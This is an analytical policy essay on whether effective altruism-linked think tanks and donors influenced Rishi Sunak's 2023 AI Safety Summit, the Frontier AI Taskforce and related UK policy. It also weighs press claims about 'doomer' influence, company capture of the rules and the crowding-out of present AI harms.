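Whittlestone worked at DSIT one day a week on secondment, but it isn't clear when she started. According to press reports, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) wrote in its August update that the secondment was still being arranged and that its purpose was to help with AI policy before the summit. In the meantime, she was informally advising several of the department's teams. After the summit, CLTR wrote in *Reflections on the AI summit and fringe events* that she "has taken on" the secondment, and described the work as advice on regulation.

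She therefore started sometime between August and the weeks after the summit. Even if she had started on 1 September, she would have spent only about nine days at DSIT before the summit opened. There is documentary evidence of the secondment, but none that it affected the summit. Her earlier informal advice is known only from reports, though it may have mattered more because officials were still deciding what the summit would cover.

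CLTR did not say who paid for Jess Whittlestone's day at DSIT. If CLTR paid, its donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn in the years before, were helping to fund an adviser inside a government department. Whittlestone was also connected to the other main group, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), whose *Jess Whittlestone* page lists her as an affiliate. GovAI also seconded staff to DSIT, but it described the secondments only as help with "implementation capacity" and did not name the staff or their tasks.

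Luke Kemp, a research affiliate at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told reporters he had expressed reservations about such placements. He said there had been a push to move people directly from existential risk groups into policy jobs, and that these groups could not be trusted as fair regulators or scholars while they were so closely connected to the companies. Whittlestone said she shared the concern about companies dominating the discussion and had been asking for more independent experts at the summit. Both had a point, because DSIT badly needed people who understood the technology, and a researcher who writes papers with OpenAI's staff is not fully independent of OpenAI.

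At least four of the July paper's 24 authors, including Whittlestone, are documented as working for the government or advising it within a few months of publication. Jade Leung of OpenAI joined the Taskforce in October. Divya Siddarth, a founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, was already there on loan, and Sara Hooker of Cohere's research lab reviewed the government's main discussion paper for the summit. If officials picked up ideas from the July paper, they are at least as likely to have heard them from these people as from a single presentation.

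### Recruitment and training

Effective altruists were receptive to the Taskforce's job advertisement on the EA Forum and Matt Clifford's appeal at EA Global. They were "scrambling" to join the Taskforce and the summit, an AI safety researcher told reporters. The researcher said one of them had remarked that Sunak was not the "optimal" candidate, but at least knew about "X-risk", the movement's shorthand for existential risk. This account is second-hand and comes from one unnamed person, but it fits the advice of 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service, which recommended technical research on AI safety and work on AI governance as the top two careers.

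GovAI has recorded that former fellows of its EA-funded programme took full-time jobs at AISI, but did not say how many. It is also not known how many people applied to the Taskforce after seeing the advertisement on the forum, or how many of them got jobs.

The evidence that the training course influenced policy is weaker. BlueDot Impact said that former students of its AI safety course had gone on to OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and GovAI, but press reports identified only one British official on it, Chiara Gerosa, who was one of its teachers. Officials who took the course might have become more worried about losing control of AI, but no public evidence shows how many enrolled or what they did differently afterwards, so any effect on policy is inferred.

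### Who prepared the summit

Clifford and Jonathan Black, a former senior diplomat, led the summit preparations as Sunak's representatives. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, opened the formal consultations in early September. Clifford and Black then began talking to other governments and to AI companies, while Donelan held a roundtable with civil society groups. Clifford shared the movement's concern about AI, but Black has no known tie to the movement.

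The UK government announced four official events before the summit, hosted by the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the trade association techUK and the Royal Society, none of which is an EA organisation. The results were supposed to "feed directly into the Summit planning", but the first event was on 11 October, and the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023) had already set out the summit's scope on 25 September. The events could therefore influence how participants discussed the subject, but not the choice of subject. CLTR had presented its paper before the government made that choice.

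Officials chose two kinds of risk, misuse and loss of control. Misuse included the risk that AI might help someone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack. Loss of control meant that advanced systems might stop acting in line with human values and intentions. Officials accepted that misinformation, discrimination and mass automation were also important, but thought existing work in the UK and in bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe could deal with them better.

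Security officials had their own reasons to put misuse on the agenda. The inclusion of loss of control is better evidence of influence from people in or near the EA movement, who had worked on it for years when few others did. But Ian Hogarth, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had all publicly warned about it that spring. The evidence that CLTR influenced the choice of these risks is therefore indirect and weak. Officials also departed from the July paper by including some narrow AI systems, because they could not be sure how general the riskiest future systems would be.

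Two weeks before the summit, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that Sunak himself wanted other countries to describe AI as capable of causing "catastrophic harm". He largely succeeded, as the governments at Bletchley agreed that the most advanced models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

### The guest list

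Clifford had expected about 100 people, split roughly between ministers, company heads, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). The UK government's final list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), contained 120 governments and organisations besides the British hosts: 46 from academia and civil society, 40 from industry, 27 governments and seven multilateral organisations.

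Six of the 120 were EA donors or groups that EA donors had started or mainly funded: Open Philanthropy, the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety, the Collective Intelligence Project, CLTR and GovAI. Three more had looser financial ties to EA donors: the Future of Life Institute, RAND and Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal. The last column below leaves out universities and their institutes, academies and public bodies.

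| What counts as an EA link | All 120 | 46 in academia and civil society | 19 think tanks, campaign groups and other non-profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA donors and groups they started or mainly funded | 6 (5%) | 6 (13%) | 6 (32%) |
| Any known financial tie to EA donors | 9 (8%) | 9 (20%) | 8 (42%) |

These figures are minimums, because other guests may have received EA grants that nobody has identified. Including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which all had some connection to the movement, would raise the total to 12, or 10 per cent. The figures count organisations, not people, and some organisations may have sent more than one person.

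EA-linked groups were thus a small part of the summit but a large share of the non-profits there. This was partly because officials wanted guests "who have already done thinking in this area", and EA donors had been paying people to think about the dangers of advanced AI for years. That criterion would have favoured EA-linked groups even if the organisers had never heard of effective altruism.

However, the organisers also invited groups beyond the movement's allies, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Mozilla Foundation, all known mainly for work on the harms AI was already causing. The University of Cambridge was not on the list, so its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had no place in its own name. Industry had more than six times as many places as the six groups closest to EA donors. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety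 Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of the 40 industry organisations had their headquarters in the United States. Allen & Overy's *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do* noted that trade unions and other non-profits criticised the list in an open letter.

Whittlestone attended the first day of the Bletchley summit for CLTR. GovAI had published suggestions for what the summit should achieve, and made remarks there.

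### The documents for the summit

Officials thanked eight expert reviewers in *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper on what frontier AI could do and how it might go wrong. Two of them, Bengio and Paul Christiano, had funding ties to EA donors. According to Byline Times (2023), Christiano was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it made its grant to OpenAI, where he worked at the time.

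Three other reviewers worked for AI companies: Hooker, William Isaac of Google DeepMind and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face. Another, Arvind Narayanan, was a Princeton computer scientist well known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. Officials stressed that the reviewers had only provided comments and did not necessarily share the views in the paper. The effect of their comments on the paper is not documented.

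People preoccupied with extinction don't seem to have controlled the discussion paper. In it, officials wrote that some experts thought certain risks were overstated, and they described the models' weaknesses at length, including false answers and poor long-term planning. They called a loss of trust in the technology "the overarching risk", because it would deny people AI's benefits. In April, before Sunak began to talk about existential threats, ministers had given much the same reason for caring about safety.

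CLTR played a more active part in a second document, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. It covered nine practices, including testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Officials wrote that they had collaborated with research institutes, academics, companies and civil society. CLTR says it "contributed to and reviewed some parts", especially those on model reporting, information sharing and how companies manage risk.

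CLTR's influence is easiest to trace in the policy on reporting. Mulani and Whittlestone had proposed that companies share information about new models with the government. Anderljung and colleagues then wrote of giving regulators "visibility into frontier AI development". In October the UK government used almost the same phrase, saying that reporting "increases government visibility into frontier AI development and deployment". CLTR had a documented part in the drafting, which makes the similar wording stronger evidence than it would be alone. The drafts are not public, so it is unclear who wrote the sentence.

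CLTR got its subject into the text but did not get the legal duty it wanted. The UK government presented the practices as a "potential list" for companies to consider, and none had to follow them.

### What the summit produced

The Bletchley Declaration was the main diplomatic result. The governments that signed it, including those of China and the United States, did not promise to pass any particular law.

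Leading AI companies had published their safety policies on 27 October, the same day as the paper on emerging processes. They did so because Donelan had asked them to in September, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Outsiders could now compare the companies' promises, although nobody could enforce them.

Governments and companies agreed a voluntary testing plan on the second day. In the UK government's *Statement on safety testing*, governments said they planned to invest in their own ability to test, depending on their circumstances, and to share results where this was safe. They would also work towards common methods and, in time, common standards. Britain offered AISI as its contribution. Christiano's organisation and others like it had shown that outsiders could run such tests, but Sunak had been asking companies for access since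 the spring, so EA-funded groups influenced how the tests worked more than the decision to have them.

Participants at the roundtables also raised worries like those in the July paper. In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries*, the chairs noted the proliferation problem, which is that nobody can withdraw a freely downloadable model once it turns out to be dangerous. One session was entirely about losing control of frontier AI. Open release was still contentious at the summit, according to CLTR, and many people outside the EA movement had the same worry.

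CLTR was pleased with the summit but asked governments to tell companies what responsible development should look like, instead of "looking to them too much for the answers". It also called for detailed discussion of regulation at the next summit, due in South Korea six months later.

The participating countries also backed an international report on the science of AI safety, chaired by Bengio. His scientific reputation is enough to explain both this appointment and his place on the Taskforce's board. GovAI later pointed out that the interim version cited *Frontier AI Regulation*.

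## What did the press say about "doomer" influence on Sunak, and does it hold up?

The best-known claim that effective altruists changed British AI policy comes from Laurie Clarke's September 2023 Politico article, *How Silicon Valley Doomers Are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*. Most of what she reported about grants and jobs is accurate. But she didn't show that the people she named were shaping Sunak's plans, mainly because the ties she documented best date from after he had changed course. Other journalists covering the government that autumn blamed the AI companies or attributed its plans to ordinary politics, and some didn't mention effective altruism.

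### An older suspicion

Critics accused the effective altruism movement of infiltrating British politics before Sunak showed much interest in extinction risk. *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It’s Time We Woke Up* (Tiratelli, 2023) appeared on the left-wing site Novara Media on 7 April, six days before Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" and more than two weeks before ministers announced the £100 million. It began with the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried. Only months earlier, Tiratelli wrote, the movement had a bestselling book and glowing profiles, and was spending millions of dollars to become a leading funder of the US Democratic party. The article's photograph showed Wes Streeting, a Labour frontbencher, rather than anyone in Sunak's government.

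### Politico's claims

Clarke's article followed the Taskforce's announcement of its first advisers and partners on 7 September. She drew on public grant records, an August update from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), named critics such as Luke Kemp, and at least one anonymous AI safety researcher. She held the movement and its donors mainly responsible for the government's new interest in extreme risks.

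| Politico's claim | How it compares with the public record |
|---|---|
| EA donors funded three of the Taskforce's first four partners | Correct for the four with their own entries; at least four of six if one adds RAND and Redwood Research |
| Open Philanthropy gave David Krueger $1 million | Possible, but its public notices for his work add up to about $390,000 |
| CLTR presented its proposals to Sunak's advisers at No 10 | Plausible, but known only from CLTR's own update |
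| The March white paper spent four words on existential risk | Exaggerated, since officials also named the existential risks of artificial general intelligence |
| Effective altruists broadly want superintelligent AI "at all costs" | False as a general statement |
| "Doomers" were shaping Sunak's plans | Possible in part, but not shown |

Clarke's account of who had paid whom was therefore well supported. A copy of her article that has circulated online calls Holden Karnofsky "Harold" and gets the name of the Collective Intelligence Project wrong, but these errors, whoever made them, don't affect the argument. The phrase "Silicon Valley" is more misleading. It fits Dustin Moskovitz and the AI companies, but CLTR's largest identified donor before 2023 was Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian, and the research groups that advised the government had developed in London, Oxford and Cambridge.

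The word "shaping" is the main problem, because Krueger's appointment, the partnerships and CLTR's presentation all came after Sunak had announced the summit. Clarke's strongest evidence could help explain what the Taskforce did next, but not why Sunak wanted a summit on AI safety.

A stronger case would start with Matt Clifford, who was advising the government by April and already knew Sunak. According to a profile of Clifford on Magzter, a digital newsstand, he saw an early AI tool through the investor Reid Hoffman and asked whether Hoffman had shown it to any governments. He then arranged a meeting between Sunak, who was not yet prime minister, and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Several unnamed sources said the demonstration impressed Sunak but that he did not immediately understand its implications. ChatGPT's success later surprised Sunak, and the government turned to Clifford for help.

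If the profile is right, Clifford had given Sunak access to the head of a leading AI company before ChatGPT came out. This is more concrete than anything known about CLTR's contact with the prime minister, but it fits poorly with a story about effective altruists because Clifford brought in a company. Clifford's own first reaction to the tool was to text his wife, "What are our kids going to do?", which sounds like worry about jobs rather than extinction. The meeting also doesn't seem to have changed Sunak's policy at the time.

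Nobody has published a report that identifies a decision Sunak was about to take, a person from the effective altruism movement who objected, and a different decision afterwards. There is a report of this kind about the US vice-president, Kamala Harris. ITPro Today reported that her office had helped get civil society leaders invited to Bletchley, and listed three who were expected to attend, including the AI researcher Deb Raji. The report relied on a single anonymous source and could be wrong, but others can check it because it identifies who intervened, what they wanted and what they got.

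### "At all costs"

Clarke wrote that despite the risks, effective altruists "broadly believe super-intelligent AI should be pursued at all costs". One reader sympathetic to the movement stopped at that sentence because it was inaccurate. Another thought it was not so far from the truth. This reader said that some rationalists think an amazing future requires superintelligent AI, but that most effective altruists would find pursuing it "at all costs" abhorrent.

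The second reader seems right, and arithmetic shows why longtermists in particular would reject the phrase. Suppose humanity could flourish for a million years with the help of superintelligent AI, and that developing it carefully would take 20 years longer but cut the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. The delay would lose 0.002 per cent of that future, while the extra safety would save an average of 5 per cent. Someone who reasons like this may badly want the technology but will accept a very long wait for it.

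People with ties to the movement also acted in ways that don't fit Clarke's description. In July, GovAI and CLTR researchers had proposed that companies might need a licence to train the most dangerous models. But the movement also helped fund and found AI companies, so critics had reason to doubt how much its leading figures wanted to slow them down. In a discussion of a later Politico story, *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, one commenter cited Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. She had complained that many EA institutions did not want to fund public campaigns for a pause because they could lose influence with the companies. Institutions could do this and still care a great deal about safety, and her complaint is much easier to defend than Clarke's sentence.

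Other effective altruists worried less about the article's accuracy than about what it meant for them. A community organiser in the Netherlands thought the movement invited such coverage by concentrating on a few powerful people, and doubted that anyone should try to guide society without wider public participation. Someone else replied that bad press was mostly a result of success, and expected that if Sunak had dismissed the dangers, journalists would instead have written about Silicon Valley "accelerationists" shaping his plans. A third thought the government's attention to existential risk was well worth a few negative articles.

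These people largely took the movement's influence for granted and argued about its downsides. They had no inside knowledge of Downing Street, so their confidence is poor evidence that the influence was real. Others who feared an AI catastrophe did not see a victory. One of them called the government's talk of safety "safety-washing", because the Taskforce's £100 million seemed meant for building larger AI systems in a global race.

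### The replies

A government spokesperson disputed that effective altruism had influenced AI policy. The reply that Clifford stood outside the movement's core doesn't rule out influence, since an outsider can still bring its ideas to a prime minister. Governments rarely admit that an outside group has changed their minds, so the government would have issued much the same denial whether or not Clarke was right. Publishing Clifford's advice from the spring would have been more convincing.

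CLTR had reasons to describe its influence differently to different people, since donors like to hear that a think tank has changed policy, while journalists may treat the same success as a scandal. Jess Whittlestone told critics that she too wanted more independent experts at the summit, which avoided the question of how much CLTR had achieved.

Open Philanthropy answered a broader version of the charge two years later, after the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt called it by far the largest donor behind the warnings about AI. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that AI had enormous potential to speed up science and economic growth but also posed "some unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. The organisation said it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on those risks. This is a reasonable answer to the accusation that its staff simply predict doom,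 but it doesn't address whether a donor that pays for much of a field's expert work has too much say over what governments hear.

Haydn Belfield, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and had contributed to *Future Proof*, was one of the people who had been trying to persuade the government. He replied that the lobbying had stayed the same while the world had changed.

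There is good evidence for part of this. Belfield and his co-authors had made many of their proposals two years earlier, when ministers spent very little on them. Concern about superintelligence had also reached Downing Street before then. In *Mind games* (The Spectator Australia, 2023), a former member of Dominic Cummings's No 10 team wrote that they had often talked to researchers at AI companies, some of whom were frightened by what they were building and believed they were much closer to superintelligence than the public knew. Cummings left Downing Street in November 2020, so if worried people with access to the prime minister's office were enough to produce a taskforce, Britain should have had one well before 2023.

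GovAI has also given ChatGPT the credit, though it might be expected to claim more for itself. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, its account of British AI regulation, says the chatbot's arrival heightened concern that light-touch rules might not be enough, and that the government responded with the institute and the summit.

But Belfield's remark is too simple, because the lobbying also changed. Open Philanthropy provided more money after ChatGPT, and the extinction statement came out in May 2023. Belfield explains why a British prime minister suddenly needed an AI policy that year, but not why Sunak chose this one.

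### Other explanations that autumn

In October The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, blamed both effective altruism and the technology companies. Its *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023) described the Taskforce as "riddled with conflicts of interest" and said it included "several adherents" of effective altruism. The briefing profiles four people but presents only two, Paul Christiano and Krueger, as part of the movement. The profiles of Clifford and Yoshua Bengio concentrate on links to Google.

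By The Citizens' own figures, those links were substantial. Google had given Bengio's institute, Mila, about $10 million since 2016, several times the $2.4 million Open Philanthropy grant that the briefing mentions. Bengio still spent 2023 warning about the kind of system that Google was building, which is not what one would expect if the larger funder had bought his opinion.

The Citizens also found details that bear on Christiano's independence. When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI, Christiano worked at OpenAI and lived with Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director. Karnofsky later advised Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Open Philanthropy had disclosed these relationships itself, and the briefing links to that disclosure. The relationships show that this professional world was so small that a government that hired one member would soon meet the others, but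 not that Christiano gave the Taskforce bad advice.

The Citizens made some of its case through questions. After describing Christiano's background, it asked how his links to the companies and the movement had helped him, which assumes they had. His long experience was a more innocent reason to appoint him.

Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) brought the investigation to a wider audience on 30 October, but made two further errors. It said effective altruism centres on "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate more. This is one strategy within the movement, and the people in the article worked on AI directly instead. It also reported that Krueger had "personally received" about $2.3 million from EA bodies. The Citizens' list of grants does add up to that sum, including $880,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but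 at least some of the money went to institutions rather than to him, so readers could easily get the impression that donors had made him rich.

The investigators had a stronger case on transparency. The government had explained how it would handle Hogarth's conflicts of interest, but had said much less about everyone else's. Byline Times asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology what its normal policy meant in practice and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. The department did not respond, though it could easily have answered at least the second question.

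On 31 October the Guardian published *How the UK's emphasis on apocalyptic AI risk helps business*, which focused on the companies. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, criticised the idea that governments must choose between innovation and protecting consumers. According to EPIC (2023), the article linked that idea to a disproportionate focus on technology leaders' views.

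ITPro Today's report of the same day also had "doom" in its headline, but it focused on Sunak's interests and did not mention effective altruism. His party faced an election by January 2025, he was deeply unpopular, and Britain wanted a bigger AI industry. OpenAI and Anthropic had both opened London offices in the previous year. Reggie Babin, a former chief counsel to the US Senate majority leader, said that the British were "very much invested in growing the sector" and might therefore hesitate to limit it.

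The New Statesman's newsletter of 2 November, the second day of the summit, doesn't mention effective altruism either. It described a strategy of light rules and public investment to attract the European headquarters of large AI companies, and an attempt to make Britain a world leader on AI regulation. One No 10 insider called it "incredible" to have the United States, the EU and China in one room. Journalists who cover diplomacy naturally focus on diplomacy, so their silence about the movement doesn't prove that it was unimportant. But their reports show that one could give a coherent account of the summit without it.

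According to the same newsletter, Labour had just said it would make companies report to a regulator before training models above a certain level of capability. GovAI and CLTR researchers had asked for something much like this in July, and Sunak had declined to legislate. On this point Labour was closer to the EA-funded think tanks than Sunak was, which fits badly with Clarke's story that they were shaping his plans. The similarity is only weak evidence that Labour got the idea from them.

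City AM's *Obsessing about the existential risk of god-like AI misses the point* offered a more tactical explanation. It reported that a participant at a Conservative Party conference roundtable had said you had to make the subject "about life and death" to get people to the table, and it suggested that the summit's organisers had done this. One remark by an unnamed participant is weak evidence of what the organisers were thinking, but the tactic would have made sense. Gill counted the high-profile guests, including Harris, the European Commission president and Elon Musk, among Sunak's successes, and a conference on procurement standards would have struggled to attract them.

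### Who counts as a doomer?

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day at Bletchley. He wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that "doomers" was a mocking name sometimes used for people who saw a looming existential risk. His example was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who argued that people had set out to create something cleverer than themselves and looked likely to succeed.

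Martin found two other camps at the summit. The optimists worried little about the technology's downsides, and Meta had sent its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, to make their case. Martin put himself among the "securo-pragmatists", who thought AI raised many separate problems, each manageable with enough preparation. In his account, doomers dominated some discussions, "but by no means all". He was sceptical of the doomers' arguments but still thought the summit was a very good idea. His account is therefore useful evidence against the view that they had captured it, though he saw only one of the two days.

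Sunak does not fit neatly into any of the three camps. He warned that humanity might lose control of AI completely, but he called this extreme and unlikely, and he was reluctant to regulate. Martin thought Sunak faltered when he tried to combine the remote danger with the benefits and the practical risks, and that Harris did it a little better.

Journalists used "doomer" for different kinds of people. Just after the summit, GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) applied it to Musk, who ran an AI company and had appeared on stage with Sunak. Clarke used it for advisers, researchers and think tanks with ties to effective altruism. LeCun had used it in the spring for people who feared AI generally. By LeCun's definition, Geoffrey Hinton would be a doomer despite having no known EA funding, while an effective altruist working on malaria nets would not. Evidence that Sunak listened to "doomers" therefore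 does not by itself show that he listened to the effective altruism movement, though Clarke's title makes the two easy to confuse.

### How the story spread

Byline Times referred its readers to Politico for more on Christiano's organisation and the effect of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak. The two publications are therefore not fully independent sources for this claim, although The Citizens had also gathered its own records.

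Politico later examined Open Philanthropy's connection to the Horizon fellowship, which places AI specialists in American government offices. The commenter who had cited Elmore accused Politico of "a history of bad-faith EA coverage" and offered the earlier discussion of Clarke's article as proof. That discussion identifies a false generalisation, but one wrong sentence in an article with mostly accurate figures doesn't establish that Politico had a bad motive.

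Other writers repeated the conclusion in stronger language. In December, Orlowski (2023), also a Telegraph columnist, wrote in the magazine spiked that Western political elites were listening to well-funded "cultists" and had let "the weirdos" take them in. His article, *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI*, makes a claim that nobody can check, whereas Clarke named specific advisers and listed their grants.

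The Daily Beast then told the same story about Washington, where a State Department-funded report had compared the threat from AI to nuclear weapons and recommended possible jail time for unauthorised AI development. The Daily Beast's headline said doomers "have infiltrated" the capital, the same verb Tiratelli had used about British politics.

The AI Now Institute, which had been a guest at Bletchley, later cited Clarke's article in support of a broader claim. In *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, it argued that concern about existential risk had often eclipsed the material harms of corporate AI in policy fights. The surrounding passage is about Altman's changing position before Congress and governments' retreat from regulation. Clarke had reported on a few dozen people around one British prime minister, and her evidence was weakest on whether they had changed what the government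 did, which was the point AI Now needed it to support.

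## Did the focus on frontier AI serve the companies or crowd out present harms?

The critics in Clarke's Politico article made three objections to the government's focus on frontier AI, and each would matter even if effective altruists had never influenced Sunak. They said that worry about future models displaced work on harms AI was already causing, such as bias, lost privacy and lost jobs, that the focus gave AI companies too much say over the rules, and that too narrow a group of experts set the agenda. The evidence is strongest for the complaint about narrow expertise and weakest for the claim that present harms were crowded out. It also shows that the government depended on the companies' goodwill, though more because of their money and control of the models than because of effective altruism.

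### The open letter

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners combined these objections in an open letter to Sunak. Three groups coordinated it: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents most British unions; Connected by Data, which campaigns for the public to have a say over data and AI; and Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. The signatories included American and European union confederations, Amnesty International, Liberty, Consumers International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*).

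They called the summit a "closed door event" that was too concerned with remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wrote that AI was already harming millions of people: employers were firing workers by algorithm, lenders were profiling applicants unfairly, and police were using discredited software to predict crime. In the full text, published by the TUC, they wanted a wide range of experts and the communities most exposed to AI to have an "equal seat at the table" at the summit and afterwards. They did not ask for a particular law or deny that future risks existed. They thought that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing later ones.

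Their complaint about exclusion was only partly right, since two of the letter's signatories, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, were on the guest list. The unions had a stronger case. Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, said the organisers had denied unions proper representation, although employers were already using AI to help decide whom to hire and fire.

Most of the letter's examples involve specialised software rather than frontier AI. An institute that tests the newest general-purpose models can do little about a lender's scoring system, whatever its staff believe about extinction risk. Regulators, courts and Parliament can do much more. The crowding-out objection therefore depends on whether the government's interest in extreme risks led it to do less through them.

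### Did extreme risks crowd out present ones?

Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, called the talk of existential risk "a really dangerous distraction" from the discussions Britain needed about regulation. The editors of *Nature* also urged people in 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* quotes their view to answer it.

Aitken and eleven colleagues later set out the case at length in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell et al., 2024). They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the problems they found into 14 categories, covering harms to individuals, society and the natural world. They argued that the Bletchley summit had favoured speculative catastrophes over such problems and left a "visibility gap". Their review is good evidence that researchers had documented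 many present harms. But they did not measure how much attention ministers gave those harms before and after Sunak's change of course, so they did not show that one concern had displaced the other.

Spokespeople for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied that their groups worked on the whole range of risks. After the summit, CLTR reported that speakers at the AI Fringe, a series of public events held alongside it, had agreed more than they disagreed. Many thought that frontier risks and the risks of existing systems both mattered. But someone can sincerely hold this view and still compete with others for a minister's time.

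The best direct test of whether warnings about existential risk distract from AI's present harms looked at public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms, such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated AI's dangers.

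The headlines about existential threats raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. Even after reading them, participants remained more worried about immediate harms than about extinction.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. It did not reappear in the larger third experiment, so it may well have been chance. But only the second experiment had British participants (1,500 of them), so the evidence about Britain is much thinner than the total number of participants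 suggests.

A person can worry about extinction without worrying any less about unfair loans, but a department has limited staff. If it has ten officials working on AI and moves four of them to a summit, it has six left for everything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

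*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. One version is that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, which draws attention away from present harms. For this to hold, investment must have risen, the talk must have caused the rise, and the added investment must have made people neglect present harms. The second step is doubtful because ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about existential risk. The third is also doubtful because companies have commercial reasons to care about immediate harms that damage their brands.

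Britain's history before 2023 also weakens the crowding-out objection. For years, politicians talked mainly about bias and other present harms but still decided against new laws on AI. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, MPs on the science committee raised concerns about bias in 2016 but wanted more study before regulation. A House of Lords committee proposed a voluntary code in 2018 and thought existing rules were enough. In 2022, ministers asked regulators to prefer guidance and voluntary measures. Sunak's government took the same approach in its March 2023 white paper, before he began to talk about extinction. His change of course therefore did not displace a plan for a broad AI law.

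Ministers had first intended the Taskforce's budget for building and adopting AI, so spending it on safety research mostly displaced industrial policy and did not take money from work on discrimination. In February 2024 the government also announced more funding and guidance for existing regulators, but no major new powers.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it now has £66 million a year. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) estimates that established systems of safety regulation typically cost more than £100 million a year to run well. By that estimate, even if the government had closed AISI and given its whole budget to an AI regulator, the money would not have been enough to run the regulator well. Dealing seriously with present harms needed a separate decision to spend much more, and the focus on extreme risks was not the only obstacle to that decision.

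Damini Satija of Amnesty International gave a stronger example of neglect. In the week before the summit, Sunak praised AI tools for clamping down on benefit fraud without mentioning research that found such systems discriminatory. His enthusiasm for AI explains this omission at least as well as his fear of it.

Parliament also continued to consider present harms. A House of Lords committee concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* notes. The committee did not, however, rule out a catastrophe.

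The focus on frontier AI could still have crowded out present harms in a subtler way. ChatGPT's success might have pushed ministers to act on bias or workers' rights if the summit had not given them another way to look active. The AI Now Institute argues that concern about existential risk often drew attention away from enforcing existing laws. Testing this in Britain would require comparing how officials and regulators spent their time before and after spring 2023.

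### Did the companies capture the rules?

Ministers can learn about the dangers in how banks decide on loans from banks, borrowers and the financial regulator, but the company building a model that does not exist yet knows far more about it than anyone else. Aitken said that talk of frontier models was a way of suggesting that "you need to have Big Tech in the room". Regulators of any technical industry depend on its companies to some extent, and aviation regulators also have to talk to aircraft makers. This becomes regulatory capture if the companies then get the rules they want.

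In AlgorithmWatch's position paper, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp argue that extinction is a convenient risk for AI companies to discuss because it does not threaten their profits. If AI stays under control, the profits continue, and if it does not, profits no longer matter. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, worries that the word "safety" could make exploitative AI look respectable. Both arguments explain why companies might like the subject. But Loi, Müller and Spielkamp do not consider that a government could take the risk seriously enough to delay the companies' next model by six months, which the companies would dislike.

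Critics feared that the licensing proposal in the July 2023 paper by GovAI and CLTR researchers would entrench the leading companies, which could most easily afford to comply. Britain never introduced a licence, so that harm did not happen.

Andrea Miotti, who led strategy and governance at Conjecture, the AI safety company in which Hogarth had held shares, made a different charge. He was himself alarmed about advanced AI, but he told Politico that effective altruists had become so mixed up with the companies that the AI branch of the movement was "very subservient" to them. He called this "a real regulatory capture story". Miotti thought the people who worried about frontier AI were too weak to restrain its makers. A tougher policy on frontier models would have answered his objection but strengthened Aitken's, since she wanted the government to think less about frontier AI.

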